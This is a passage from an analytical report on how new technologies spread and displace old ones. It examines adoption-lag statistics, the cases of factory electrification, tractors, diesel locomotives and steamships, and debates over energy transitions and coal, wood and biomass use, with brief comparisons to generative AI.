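As with Pakistan's cotton, the speeds measured in the cross-country estimates can depend heavily on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954, but they date 3G and 4G from the first commercial service. They date wind power from a large Danish turbine of 1978. In the International Energy Agency's figures, 1978 is the year wind power reached the market, 21 years after the prototype. Starting from that prototype would raise wind power's average lag from 23 years to 44. If 4G were counted as a new version of the mobile phone, which they date from 1973, its lag would grow by 36 years. The starting date for generative AI is especially favourable because it is the release of ChatGPT, a finished product that anyone with an internet connection could try.

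A less obvious problem is that the formula cannot place a technology's arrival later than the first year of a country's data, because it has no value for years before arrival. For four of the newest technologies, the estimated lag is almost exactly the time between the chosen invention date and the first year of data.

| Technology | Invention date used | First year of data | Years between | Median estimated lag |
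|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 1973 | 2010 | 37 | 37 |
| 2G | 1991 | 2000 | 9 | 9 |
| 3G | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | 7 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2012 | 3 | 3 |

Some of this match may be genuine, because agencies tend to start counting a technology around the time it spreads, but the estimates may also partly reflect when the counting began. Fink and colleagues also report that lags shortened by 0.9 percent with each later year of invention before 1990, and by 5.7 percent after. The post-1990 figure comes entirely from the three mobile networks in the table, so I would not put much weight on it.

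Recent technologies have also had less time for long lags to occur. Suppose countries adopt a technology at an even pace over 60 years, so the true average lag is 30 years. Fifteen years after the invention, only a quarter have adopted it, and their average lag is 7.5 years. A country that still had no 4G network in 2023 could not yet add its lag to the 4G average, whereas the average for ships includes lags of up to 180 years.

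The choice of technologies has a similar effect. Fink and colleagues, following Comin and Mestieri, restrict the CHAT part of their sample to major technologies that both rich and poor countries have widely adopted. Such a list can include an invention from 1850 that took a century to spread, but not yet an equally slow one from 1990. The selection can therefore create a trend, which leaving out failures would not do by itself if it affected every period equally.

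Technologies that can use existing networks do spread faster. ChatGPT needed no new cables or devices. According to WIPO, the United States' share of traffic to generative AI services fell from more than 70 percent at launch to about 25 percent a month later. Generative AI's lag excludes the decades that companies and governments spent building the internet, whereas the telegraph's lag includes the time it took to put up the wires. WIPO attributes the slow start of electric cars partly to their need for chargers and more grid capacity. ChatGPT's quick spread is therefore poor evidence of how fast a technology that needs its own equipment will spread.

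Even so, the time to first use has probably fallen over the long run. Comin and Hobijn found a decline that began well before the digital era, and adoption of household goods in the United States sped up on a measure that does not require an invention date. The size of the recent acceleration is much less certain, and the evidence for it comes mostly from digital technologies.

### First use and displacement

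An adoption date records when a new technology arrived but doesn't show what happened to the older one. For example, CHAT's series for steam and motor ships cannot show whether the tonnage of sailing ships rose or fell after the newer ships arrived. Some countries also had little to displace. Fink and colleagues describe developing countries that adopted mobile phones without first building extensive landline networks, so a short adoption lag there can coincide with almost no displacement.

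Earlier arrival does not shorten the takeover either. Suppose a technology's market share follows a logistic curve with a growth rate k of 0.1 per year, and first use means one-thousandth of the market. It then takes about 69 years to go from first use to half of the market, whether the adoption lag is 50 years or five. With the shorter lag, it reaches half of the market 74 years after its invention instead of 119.

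Intensity of use is a closer measure of displacement, but it still covers only the new technology. It can rise because the new technology replaces the old one or because people use it for additional work. The model in Comin and Mestieri Ferrer assumes that older technologies always stay in production while their share of total output declines. Its results therefore cannot test whether that share declined, or show whether the total amount of an old technology in use ever fell.

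## Case histories: factory motors, farm tractors, locomotives and ships

Histories of single industries often include figures for both the old technology and the new one, so they can show when the old one went out of use. Four well-known cases are the replacement of steam power by electric motors in American factories, of horses by tractors on American farms, of steam locomotives by diesels on American railways, and of sail by steam in the British merchant fleet. For each case it is possible to date the first workable version of the new technology, the point when it had half of the market, and the point when the old technology became marginal, which here means it had about a tenth of the market.

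### Electric motors in American factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

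Electric motors first drove factory machines in about 1883, and reliable motors of more than one horsepower appeared in 1885. Most early users replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor turned 1,200 looms. A few firms in the 1890s adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A department could then start, stop or break down without affecting the others. Unit drive, which spread later, gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

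These arrangements made new kinds of building practical. In 1897 a wheel company in Connecticut built a factory with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft. With unit drive, roofs could be lighter because they no longer held up shafts and pulleys, and managers had more freedom to arrange machines to suit the work.

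Devine gives the electric share of factory power for 1899, 1909 and 1929, along with total capacity. The table's 1919 share is interpolated along a logistic curve, and its last column is total capacity multiplied by the non-electric share.

| Year | Electric share | Total capacity (million horsepower) | Non-electric capacity (million horsepower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 9.9 | over 9.3 |
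| 1909 | 25% | 18.6 | 13.9 |
| 1919 | about 52% | 29.4 | about 14 |
| 1929 | 78% | 43.2 | 9.5 |

The curve crosses 50 percent in about 1918, which fits Devine's statement that electricity had overtaken steam by 1920. If the curve continued, electric motors reached 90 percent in the late 1930s. Non-electric power grew by about half between 1899 and 1909 even though its share fell, because total capacity nearly doubled. By 1929 non-electric power had fallen back to near its 1899 level. Factories therefore added electric motors on top of growing non-electric power at first, and the absolute amount of non-electric power declined only later.

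Factories also relied on steam more than the table shows. Between 1899 and 1909, 60 to 70 percent of motor capacity ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves, and by 1909 steam made up 71 percent of their generating capacity. In those plants the motor had replaced some of the shafts and belts, but a steam engine still burned coal in the powerhouse. Installed capacity also exaggerates the work that motors did. A motor for a group of machines only has to meet their average load plus a margin, but under unit drive each motor has to meet its own machine's peak, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity for the same machines.

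### The delay in productivity

Energy savings gave factory owners little reason to electrify quickly. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was under 1 percent of total cost. Reorganising the factory was worth far more. An engineering professor who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those manufacturers had chosen to present their results at technical meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

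Productivity in manufacturing as a whole surged in the 1920s, after motors had come to supply half of factory power and more than 30 years after reliable motors went on sale. On an index that Devine reproduces, output per hour rose 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and 72 percent between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the 1920s.

Paul David, whose threshold model of the reaper appeared earlier, made this delay famous in 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had not yet raised measured productivity. He argued that it did not pay owners to scrap serviceable factories designed for steam or water power, and that much of the gain therefore came only when new plants were built. One shoe factory in Maine kept using electric motors to turn line shafts until 1962.

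Steam power was also slow to raise national productivity, for a partly different reason. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy. National productivity can stay flat for that reason even if every early user benefits at once.

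It is hard to say how much of the American surge came from electricity. Devine's evidence is what engineers and managers said at the time, along with trends that changed direction together. Assembly lines and new management methods also spread in that decade, and electric motors made some of those changes easier but were not their only cause.

### Tractors and horses on American farms

The first petrol tractors, in the 1900s, were enormous machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, name the Bull of 1913 as the first truly small tractor and the Farmall of 1924 as the first general-purpose tractor that could work among row crops. Workable tractors therefore date from 1913 for ploughing and from 1924 for most of the fieldwork on a corn or cotton farm.

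| Year | Tractors' share of farm horsepower | Animal power (million horsepower) | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 10.8% | 21.0 | 3.6% |
| 1930 | 40.0% | 16.5 | 13.5% |
| 1940 | 64.8% | 13.6 | 23.1% |
| 1950 | 87.7% | 7.7 | 46.9% |
| 1960 | 96.6% | 3.0 | 72.3% (1959) |

Tractors supplied half of farm power by about 1934, but it took until about 1951 for half of farms to have one. Spending switched much earlier. From the mid-1920s, horses and mules made up only 15 to 30 percent of the power capacity farmers added each year, except in the worst years of the Depression. The halfway point therefore falls in the early 1920s, the mid-1930s or the early 1950s, depending on whether it is measured by added capacity, total power or the share of farms with a tractor.

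Animal power began to fall in about 1920, when tractors had 11 percent of the market. In factories, non-electric power probably kept growing until around 1913, when electricity had about 36 percent. The formula from the section on models accounts for the difference. Farm power grew by 1.6 percent a year in the 1920s and the tractor's k was about 0.17, so the threshold g/k was about 9 percent. Factory power grew by 4.2 percent a year between 1909 and 1929, with a k of about 0.12, which gives 36 percent. The growth rates and the shares come from the same data, so this calculation does not test the model.

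Horses were down to a tenth of farm power by about 1952, but 31 percent of farms still had a horse or mule in 1959. Most of those animals did very little work. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, used a random survey of farms and found that about two thirds of those that worked their animals in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days. The average horse-drawn corn or cotton planter covered 16 acres, compared with 70 for a tractor-drawn one.

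### Whether farmers were slow to switch

Tractors took about 30 years to go from 10% of farm power to 90%, and historians have disagreed about whether that was slow. Obstacles such as ignorance, a lack of credit or attachment to their horses may have kept farmers from buying a machine that would already have been profitable. Or most farmers may have been right to wait, in which case pushing them to buy earlier would have cost them money.

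Olmstead and Rhode argue that tractors made horses cheaper to use, and that many studies of farm costs missed this effect. Those studies found little difference between horses and tractors over several decades, which seems to favour waiting to buy a tractor. A horse lives for many years, so the supply could not shrink quickly when demand fell, and prices fell instead. In 1925 a mature horse cost less than half of what it had cost in 1915, after allowing for inflation. Tractors also freed land that had grown feed, and the extra crops pushed feed prices down. The costs of horses and tractors therefore looked similar for as long as the surplus of horses lasted.

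Breeders anticipated the fall in demand for horses and bred fewer of them. Raising a colt is worthwhile only if a grown horse sells for more than it costs to rear. Olmstead and Rhode call the ratio of the two "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, a ratio economists use to study investment. A lasting 10 percent fall in Dobbin's q cut the number of colts relative to the number of horses by roughly 7 to 9 percent. By the mid-1920s, six important breeding states typically had less than a third as many licensed stallions and jacks as a decade earlier. The average age of horses and mules rose from about nine years in 1923 to over 12 by 1935.

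Cheap horses slowed the adoption of tractors most in places where few farms had them. Only 1.3 percent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920 because farms and cities elsewhere were getting rid of their horses. Caterpillar dealers in California even took horses as trade-ins and shipped them to the South to keep them off the local market.

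Tractors also improved. The power take-off let a tractor's engine drive the machinery it pulled, and rubber tyres, which one maker introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Farmers took up such improvements very quickly, and within six years 95 percent of new American tractors had rubber tyres. In 1940 four fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules, mostly because tractors could not yet do every job, but by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

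Olmstead and Rhode tried to separate the causes of tractor adoption using state data from 1920 to 1959. On the scale they used, larger farms accounted for about 8 percent of the rise in tractor ownership, and falling tractor and fuel prices relative to wages accounted for another 22 percent. The remaining 70 percent was captured by the model's terms for each year, which include anything that changed across the whole country. Better tractors could plausibly explain much of this, but so could the spread of information, and the method cannot separate the two. The study also complicates the threshold model, because some farms grew to suit the tractor. In a survey of the Dakotas, 44 percent of tractor buyers had added land, by an average of 139 acres.

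The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri defended the pace at which farmers adopted tractors more directly. Their model, in which nobody lacks information or credit and everyone adopts the cheapest method, reproduced the pace of the tractor's spread between 1910 and 1960. Tractor quality mattered in the model, but wages mattered more. Horses took a lot of labour to drive and look after, so they were competitive while farm wages were low and became less so when wages rose.

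A model that fits without frictions does not prove that there were none. Banks readily accepted tractors as security for loans but often refused horses, according to people who campaigned for the horse, and larger farms could probably borrow on better terms. Wages and tractor quality also rose over much of the same period, so their effects are difficult to separate. Still, in both studies farmers had good reasons for most of the delay, and the breeding figures suggest that the industry noticed the tractor. Most of the delay seems to have been a wait for better machines, higher wages and the death of horses that farmers already owned.

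### Diesel and steam locomotives

Diesel locomotives replaced steam much faster. In a diesel-electric locomotive, an engine drives a generator, which powers motors on the axles. American railways began using them to move wagons around yards in 1925, and trials of a diesel that could haul heavy freight over long distances began in 1939. Diesels made up about a tenth of the country's locomotives just after the Second World War, outnumbered steam locomotives by about 1952, and made up around nine tenths of the total by 1957. The number of steam locomotives fell from about 40,000 in the mid-1940s to a few hundred by 1960.

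This was possible partly because diesels ran on the existing track and pulled the existing wagons. They needed far less maintenance than steam locomotives and did not have to stop for water, and one crew could control several diesels coupled together. The buyers were a fairly small number of large companies that could compare costs and borrow money. Many steam locomotives were also old, because railways had bought few during the Depression, and wartime controls on production had left a backlog of demand for diesels.

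Railways also had a strong reason to replace every steam locomotive on a line, because running even a few meant maintaining water towers, coal supplies and boiler repair shops. Much of the saving therefore came when the last one left service. Farmers faced no equivalent pressure, because an old horse could stay in the pasture at little cost.

How quickly diesel locomotives displaced steam depends partly on the starting date used. Rudolf Diesel's engine first ran successfully in 1897, 55 years before diesels outnumbered steam locomotives on American railways, and much of its improvement happened in ships, submarines and factories before anyone could build a good locomotive around it. The speed also varied by country. British Railways ended regular main-line steam services in 1968, while China was still building main-line steam locomotives in the 1980s, when it had plenty of coal and cheap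 labour.

### Steamships and sailing ships

Steamboats carried paying passengers on the Hudson River from 1807 and on the Clyde in Scotland from 1812, but the British merchant fleet had more sailing tonnage than steam tonnage until 1883. Sail had fallen to about a tenth of the fleet by around 1910. Steam therefore took about 70 years to reach half of the fleet's tonnage and nearly a century to make sail marginal.

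The main obstacle for steamships was coal, which took up space that could have held cargo. Suppose a hypothetical ship can carry 2,000 tons of coal and cargo combined and burns 25 tons of coal a day. It has room for 1,750 tons of cargo on a ten-day voyage but only 500 tons on a 60-day voyage. If a better engine halves coal use, cargo space rises by just 7 percent on the short voyage but by 150 percent on the long one. The historical pattern was the same, with steam taking over rivers, ferries and mail routes early while sailing ships kept the long hauls of bulky, cheap goods.

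Better engines then allowed steamships to serve longer routes. Compound engines, which use the same steam twice at different pressures, became practical for ocean cargo ships in the 1860s, and engines that used it three times followed in the 1880s. The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and cut the distance from Britain to India, but contrary winds made the route impractical for most sailing ships. Steamers could also refuel at coaling stations, and sailing ships often delivered the coal. Sailing ships got larger and needed fewer sailors per ton, which helped them stay in use. The idea that competition from steam spurred builders to improve sailing ships, known as the sailing ship effect, is disputed.

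British sailing tonnage kept growing until the mid-1860s, half a century after the first steamboats. Tonnage understates steam's share of the work, because a steamship could make more voyages in a year. If one ton of steamship did the work of three tons of sailing ship, steam did half the work once it had a quarter of the tonnage, which happened in the early 1870s.

Ships differed from locomotives mostly in how mature the new engine was when it arrived. Shipowners began with a crude engine that suited only short trips, and they could adopt it on each longer route only when engines became efficient enough. Railways started buying diesels in large numbers after the engine was good enough for nearly every kind of train.

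### Gradual improvement and sudden replacement

Some people who write about AI take the slow transitions of the past as a sign that AI will also take decades to change the economy. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but farmers were still ploughing with horses 200 years later. In between, engineers had to produce smooth rotary motion, cut fuel use and make engines lighter, and farms eventually needed a different kind of engine. Critics reply that people had to do all of that work, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do some of the work of fitting itself into a business.

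Conffab's *Horses* (2025) quotes an essay of the same name that treats the same history as a warning. The essay says engines improved steadily, by about 20 percent a decade for 200 years, but became equivalent to horses suddenly. By its account, horses weren't noticeably affected for the first 120 years, and then 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

Csorba gives 19.1 million horses and mules on American farms in 1930 and 7.8 million in 1950, a fall of 59 percent, so the 90 percent figure is wrong for those dates. In the agricultural census, the share of farms with a horse or mule fell from 80 percent to 54 percent. City horses cannot make up the difference, because Olmstead and Rhode report only about 380,000 horses and mules off farms by 1925. The farm total did fall by almost 90 percent from its 1918 peak of 26.7 million, but that took until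 about 1960. *What steam power and generative AI have in common* also describes a decline over 30 years rather than 20, from nearly 20 million in 1930 to under 3 million in 1960.

The decline was also surprisingly steady. Farms lost about 0.7 million animals a year in the 1920s, 0.5 million in the 1930s, 0.7 million in the 1940s and 0.6 million between 1950 and 1958. The annual rate of decline rose from about 3 percent to 10 percent, mainly because fewer animals were left.

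Other evidence supports the essay's general point better. The number of horses and mules off farms fell 82 percent, from 2.1 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925, if the two estimates are comparable. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes an even faster decline between Liverpool and Manchester, where 29 coaches ran daily in early 1830, just before the railway opened, and only one by 1833. But the railways also created work for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

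Steady improvement leads to sudden replacement when the jobs are alike. If the cost of doing a job by engine falls by 2 percent a year and the cost of using a horse stays the same, horses stay in use until the two costs meet, and then everyone with that job has a reason to switch. But farm jobs varied, and the engine became cheaper at different times for ploughing, cultivating and hauling, and for farms of different sizes. The overall change was therefore slow, even though it was made up of a series of fairly quick ones.

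Horses were always relatively better at some tasks than at others, but they did not keep even a few jobs permanently. Economists call this relative strength comparative advantage, and it protects an incumbent only while its work is worth more than its upkeep. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates this with an invented example. In a day, a horse can plough one acre, while a tractor can either plough five acres or move 50 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can move ten more ton-miles. If those ten ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep for a day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

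The speed of a change also affects workers. In Esposito and Zhang's model of AI and employment (*AI and the Two Margins of Work*, 2026), a sudden gain in efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. When the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent at the lowest point, because existing products have time to expand and new ones have time to appear. Actual losses would depend on how quickly real firms can expand.

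### The four replacements compared

The table measures motors and tractors by their share of installed horsepower, locomotives by number and ships by tonnage. Except for 1883, all dates from the halfway point onwards are approximate.

| Replacement | First workable version | Half of the market | Incumbent at about a tenth | Years from 10 to 90 percent | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
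| Electric motors, US factories | 1885 | 1918 | Late 1930s (projected) | 34 | Redesigning and rebuilding factories |
| Tractors, US farms | 1913 for ploughing, 1924 for row crops | 1934 | 1952 | 32 | Better tractors, wages and cheap horses |
| Diesel locomotives, US railways | 1925 in yards, 1939 for freight | 1952 | 1957 | 11 | A mature engine that ran on existing track |
| Steamships, British fleet | 1812 | 1883 | 1910 | 50 | Coal use on long voyages |

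Like most collections of S-curves, this one contains only successes, but the same industries also had failures. Steam engines ploughed fields before petrol tractors did but were too heavy and expensive for most farms, though an observer in 1890 might reasonably have expected them to replace the farm horse. The Union Pacific railway ran a fleet of gas-turbine locomotives in the 1950s and later replaced them with diesels. The American cargo ship *Savannah* sailed under nuclear power in the 1960s, but almost no other merchant ships adopted it.

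Hindsight also affects the starting dates. The Farmall looks like the first workable tractor for row crops because farmers went on to buy machines like it. If the tractor had failed, historians might remember the Farmall as one more machine that did not quite work. The four cases are also not independent. Three are American, and the Depression and the Second World War affected both tractors and locomotives, so their timing is weaker evidence about technology in general than it would be if the cases were independent.

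## Energy statistics: replacement or accumulation

Worldwide, older energy sources have lost much of their share of supply, but the amounts used have fallen very little. *Has There Really Never Been An Energy Transition?*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, reports that traditional biomass (mostly firewood, charcoal, crop waste and dung) supplied virtually all of the world's energy in 1800, just over half in 1900 and about 5 percent today. Coal's share fell from roughly half in 1900 to roughly a quarter today. Yet the world still uses as much biomass and coal as it ever has.

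Biomass's share of total energy use has fallen to a tenth of its 1900 level. If biomass use itself has not fallen, total energy use must have grown at least tenfold. Coal's share halved, so coal use must then have grown at least fivefold.

### The accumulation view

In *Energy transitions or additions?* (2019), the sociologists Richard York and Shannon Elizabeth Bell argued that "transition" is the wrong word for this history. Coal overtook biomass as the world's largest energy source, and oil later overtook coal, but use of the older source kept growing both times, a pattern this report calls layering. They also saw the recent growth of renewable energy as an addition to fossil fuels, and warned that calling it a transition could hinder policies to cut fossil fuel use.

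Population growth accounts for part of the pattern. World firewood production has doubled since 1960, from 1 to 2 billion cubic metres a year, while the population has grown from about 3 billion to over 8 billion. The average person therefore uses at least a quarter less firewood. That is some evidence that other fuels have been replacing wood, but twice as much wood still comes from forests.

### How one energy source can increase the use of another

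The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz goes further than York and Bell. According to *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026), Jacobin's review of his book *More and More and More*, energy analysts often say that renewables have so far added to other energy sources, but Fressoz argues that there has never been an energy transition because energy sources depend on one another. In *Bois et charbon*, an article on wood and coal, he treats it as well known that coal was added to wood, and argues that coal caused people to use far more wood.

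His main example is the timber that held up the roofs of coal mines. Pressure from the rock bent and cracked the props, so miners had to keep replacing them. In the early twentieth century, British mines used 3 to 4.5 million cubic metres of props a year. A century and a half earlier, the British had burned 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood. The date of the firewood figure is uncertain, because he puts it only one century earlier in an interview, CNRS News' *The myth of energy transition* (2025). Britain had to import nearly all of the timber for props, and in 1934 it signed an agreement with France to barter coal for them.

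Official figures support the volume of timber. In *HC Deb 13 February 1934 vol 285 c1741* (1934), from Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, a minister says Britain imported about 2.7 million loads of pitwood in 1929, when its mines produced 258 million tons of coal. A load was 40 or 50 cubic feet, depending on the kind of timber, so the imports came to between 3.0 and 3.8 million cubic metres.

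Fressoz's estimate of the land involved is harder to reproduce. He says construction timber needs about four times as much forest as the same volume of firewood, and concludes that Britain used six or seven times as much forest for energy in 1900 as it had 150 years before. But four times 3 to 4.5 million, divided by 3.6 million, is only 3.3 to 5. He may be counting wood he doesn't list.

Coal had replaced most of the wood Britain burned for heat, but mining the coal still required timber. Britain's 1929 imports of pit props came to 12 to 15 litres of timber for each ton of coal. A cubic metre of softwood gives roughly 8 gigajoules when burned and a ton of coal roughly 27, so the coal held over 200 times as much energy as the props.

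The link between coal and wood was also weaker elsewhere. Mine props made up about 30 percent of Britain's wood consumption in the 1900s but only 3 percent of America's. In the Chinese province of Shanxi, where wood was scarce, miners dug under strong layers of rock or kept their tunnels short, and produced several million tons of coal a year with hardly any timber. Fressoz himself says that coal and wood became less dependent on each other in the second half of the twentieth century.

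He makes a similar argument about oil. Cars run on oil, but they are built from steel, and in 2020 three quarters of the world's steel came from a process that burned about a billion tonnes of coal. Electric light made kerosene lamps obsolete, yet by the 2000s car headlights alone used more oil than the whole world used in 1900. The comparison shows that a new use for a fuel can outgrow the one that disappeared, but not that the loss of the old use contributed to that growth.

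At least one figure in the book looks wrong. *The Accumulation of Energies* (Bickhardt, 2025) quotes its claim that coal grew by 300 percent between 1980 and 2010, which would mean it quadrupled. But Fressoz told CNRS News that China now burns as much coal as the entire world did in 1980. China accounts for a little over half of world coal use, so the world total has only roughly doubled since 1980.

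Fressoz accepts that energy sources compete, describing them in Green European Journal's *Myths of transition* as "both in competition and in symbiosis". He told CNRS News that it is fair to speak of a transition in electricity, where engineers already know how to do without fossil fuels. But he objects that electricity causes only about 40 percent of carbon dioxide emissions, and that people often talk as if the rest would follow.

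### Countries that gave up a fuel

The Breakthrough Institute replies that there are no global energy transitions, "only local and national transitions". Traditional biomass has supplied less than 1 percent of energy in rich countries for decades. In India it fell from 42 percent of energy in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020, and 430 million people in China stopped cooking with it between 2000 and 2020. World use of biomass remains high largely because about a billion people are too poor to buy anything better. On this account, newer fuels replaced biomass wherever people could afford them.

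Britain's exit from coal power is one of the clearest cases of absolute displacement. Coal generated about 40 percent of British electricity in 2012, 22 percent in 2015 and 2 percent in 2019. The last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024, 142 years after the first public coal-fired station opened in London. A tax on carbon had made coal more expensive to burn than gas, and Britain already had gas-fired stations that could run for more hours. Wind power was growing too. Total generation fell by about a fifth between 2012 and 2024, so coal's output would have dropped even if its share had stayed the same.

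The seven-year fall from 40 to 2 percent came at the end of a much longer decline. Britain's total coal use had been falling since the 1950s, as homes, railways and factories stopped using it. Wood replaced some of the coal. Drax, formerly Britain's largest coal-fired power station, now burns wood pellets, and Fressoz estimates that it uses at least four times as much wood as the whole country did two centuries ago.

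The Canadian province of Ontario closed its coal-fired power stations at a similar pace. Coal's share of electricity there fell from 25 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008, 3 percent in 2011 and zero in 2014. The government had aimed to close them by 2007. In both places the old fuel was still plentiful, and policy drove much of the change. The old fuel may not have been scarce in earlier changes either. Campop (2025), a website by population historians at Cambridge, lists among "persistent myths" the idea that Britain turned to coal because it had used up its woods.

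However, national figures can overstate displacement. The Breakthrough Institute concedes that rich countries cut their use of coal in steelmaking and heavy industry mainly by moving the work abroad, chiefly to China. That coal use is then counted in another country's statistics.

### American energy by end use

A country's energy total can also hide changes in its homes, factories and vehicles. *Energy Transitions in U.S. History, 1800–2019* (Suits, Matteson and Moyer, 2020) estimates how much of each fuel Americans used in each sector of the economy from censuses, government reports and company records. It counts a transition as starting when a sector's dominant fuel falls below 70 percent of its peak share, and as complete when it falls below 30 percent. Seven transitions were complete by 2019.

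| Sector | Change | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Wood to coal | 1851–1870 | 19 |
| Transport | Wood to coal | 1871–1881 | 10 |
| Homes and commerce | Wood to coal | 1883–1904 | 21 |
| Industry | Away from coal | 1921–1947 | 26 |
| Transport | Coal to oil | 1921–1948 | 27 |
| Farms | Biomass, mainly horse feed, to oil | 1944–1955 | 11 |
| Homes and commerce | Coal to oil, then gas | 1946–1950 | 4 |

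Suits and colleagues give the average as 18 years, apparently counting both the first and the last year of each transition. The average difference between the dates is 17 years. Either figure makes energy transitions look faster than the takeover times reported for other technologies, mostly because of how they define a transition. If a fuel with nearly the whole market declines along a logistic curve, its share falls from 70 to 30 percent in 39 percent of the time it takes to fall from 90 to 10 percent. An 18-year transition on their definition therefore corresponds to a takeover time of about 46 years, which is within the range for tractors, motors and steamships.

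Home heating changed fastest. Coal fell from 70 to 30 percent of its peak share in four years after the Second World War, as households switched first to oil and then to natural gas. Suits and colleagues attribute the speed to infrastructure, because industry and transport had already switched and the wells, refineries and pipelines were in place before most homeowners replaced their furnaces. Coal had been much slower to enter American homes, because carrying it to rural customers was expensive for most of the nineteenth century. Once railways spread, wood's share collapsed in about 20 years.

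The four-year figure is less certain than it looks because the method of data collection changed during those four years. Annual figures start in 1949. The earlier data are mostly estimates at intervals of about ten years, with the years between filled in by scaling to production. It is fairly safe to say that coal left American homes within a decade or two of the war, but I would not rely on the exact number.

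American coal also shows that a fuel can recover after a long fall. Total coal use peaked around 1918, when coal supplied 71 percent of the country's energy, and then declined for four decades apart from a wartime rise. In 1960 this could reasonably have been called a nearly complete replacement, but power stations still burned coal, and they burned far more of it when demand for electricity boomed. Coal use reached a new peak in 2005. Over 90 percent of it went to generating electricity, which helped run air conditioners in homes that had given up coal furnaces. Coal use then halved in little more than a decade as cheap gas took over.

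### How fast energy transitions happen

Scholars also disagree about speed. The geographer Vaclav Smil argues that energy transitions always take decades, and take longer the more people use the old source. Sovacool (2016) summarises his evidence in *The history and politics of energy transitions*. Coal reached 25 percent of world energy in 1871, over 500 years after commercial mining began in England. Oil reached the same share in 1953, some 90 years after the first commercial American well.

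Sovacool countered this with ten fast transitions, which he had also presented in *How long will it take?*. They took between one and 16 years, measured in most cases from 1 to 25 percent of the market. Natural gas rose from under 2 percent of Dutch energy in 1959 to 50 percent in 1971, after the discovery of a huge gas field. In 1965, the Dutch government decided to close every coal mine in the province of Limburg within a decade. France got about 4 percent of its electricity from nuclear power in 1970 and almost 40 percent in 1982. In Indonesia, a government programme gave households a free gas stove and cylinder while cutting kerosene subsidies, and the number of gas stoves rose from 3 million to 43 million between 2007 and 2009.

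In some of the ten cases, no energy source displaced another. Better stoves in rural China and efficient lighting in Swedish offices reduced fuel and electricity use without replacing either, and air conditioning in American homes was mostly a new use. By Sovacool's figures, Danish electricity went from 90 percent oil to 95 percent coal in the five years after 1976, so a quick transition need not be towards the newer fuel.

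In *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) objected that Sovacool was comparing unlike things. He counted Brazil's switch to cars that run on petrol or ethanol as taking one year because he measured sales. These cars made up 90 percent of new sales in 2009 but only 40 percent of registered cars in 2010, and ethanol supplied 18 percent of the energy used on Brazil's roads.

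Grubler and colleagues also argued that ending the measurement at 25 percent, instead of the more usual 50 percent, halves the measured times. That correction is too large on the logistic curve they recommend. Going from 1 to 25 percent takes about 76 percent as long as going from 1 to 50 percent, so Sovacool's times should rise by about a third rather than double. Without Brazil and Kuwait, which Grubler and colleagues exclude, his range of 3 to 16 years becomes about 4 to 21. The national transitions in Western Europe that they use for comparison took 47 to 69 years, so a large gap remains after the correction.

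Their other objections explain more of that gap. Most of the fast cases involved small markets, or countries that adopted a technology after others had spent decades making it work. For 16 energy technologies, the experimental period, from first sales until 2.5 percent of potential users had adopted the technology, lasted 22 years on average. A country that buys the finished technology skips most of this. Countries that pioneer a system also tend to be slow to leave it, because they have built more around it. Britain took longer to phase out coal and steam than the southern European countries that had adopted them later and relied on them less.

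The size of a change also affects how fast it happens. Grubler and colleagues compare transport in the United States and the Soviet Union, which changed at similar speeds despite the countries' very different economies. They measure speed as the time taken to grow from 10 to 90 percent.

| Change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives on existing track | 12 years | 13 years |
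| Improving existing track | 26 years | 27 years |
| Building the railway network | 54 years | 37 and 44 years, in two waves |
| Building all transport networks | 80 years | 80 years |

Replacing the machines on an existing network took about a decade under both systems, while building the networks took a lifetime. This agrees with Suits and colleagues' findings on home heating, and with how quickly diesel replaced steam, as described in the last section. The Dutch and Indonesian cases fit this pattern less well because both governments also had to extend the gas supply, though they did so in markets far smaller than the world market and with proven technology.

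The fast cases may also be unrepresentative because of how Sovacool chose them. Grubler and colleagues point out that India ran many programmes to change household cooking fuels without results like Indonesia's. A world total includes such failures, which partly explains why it changes slowly.

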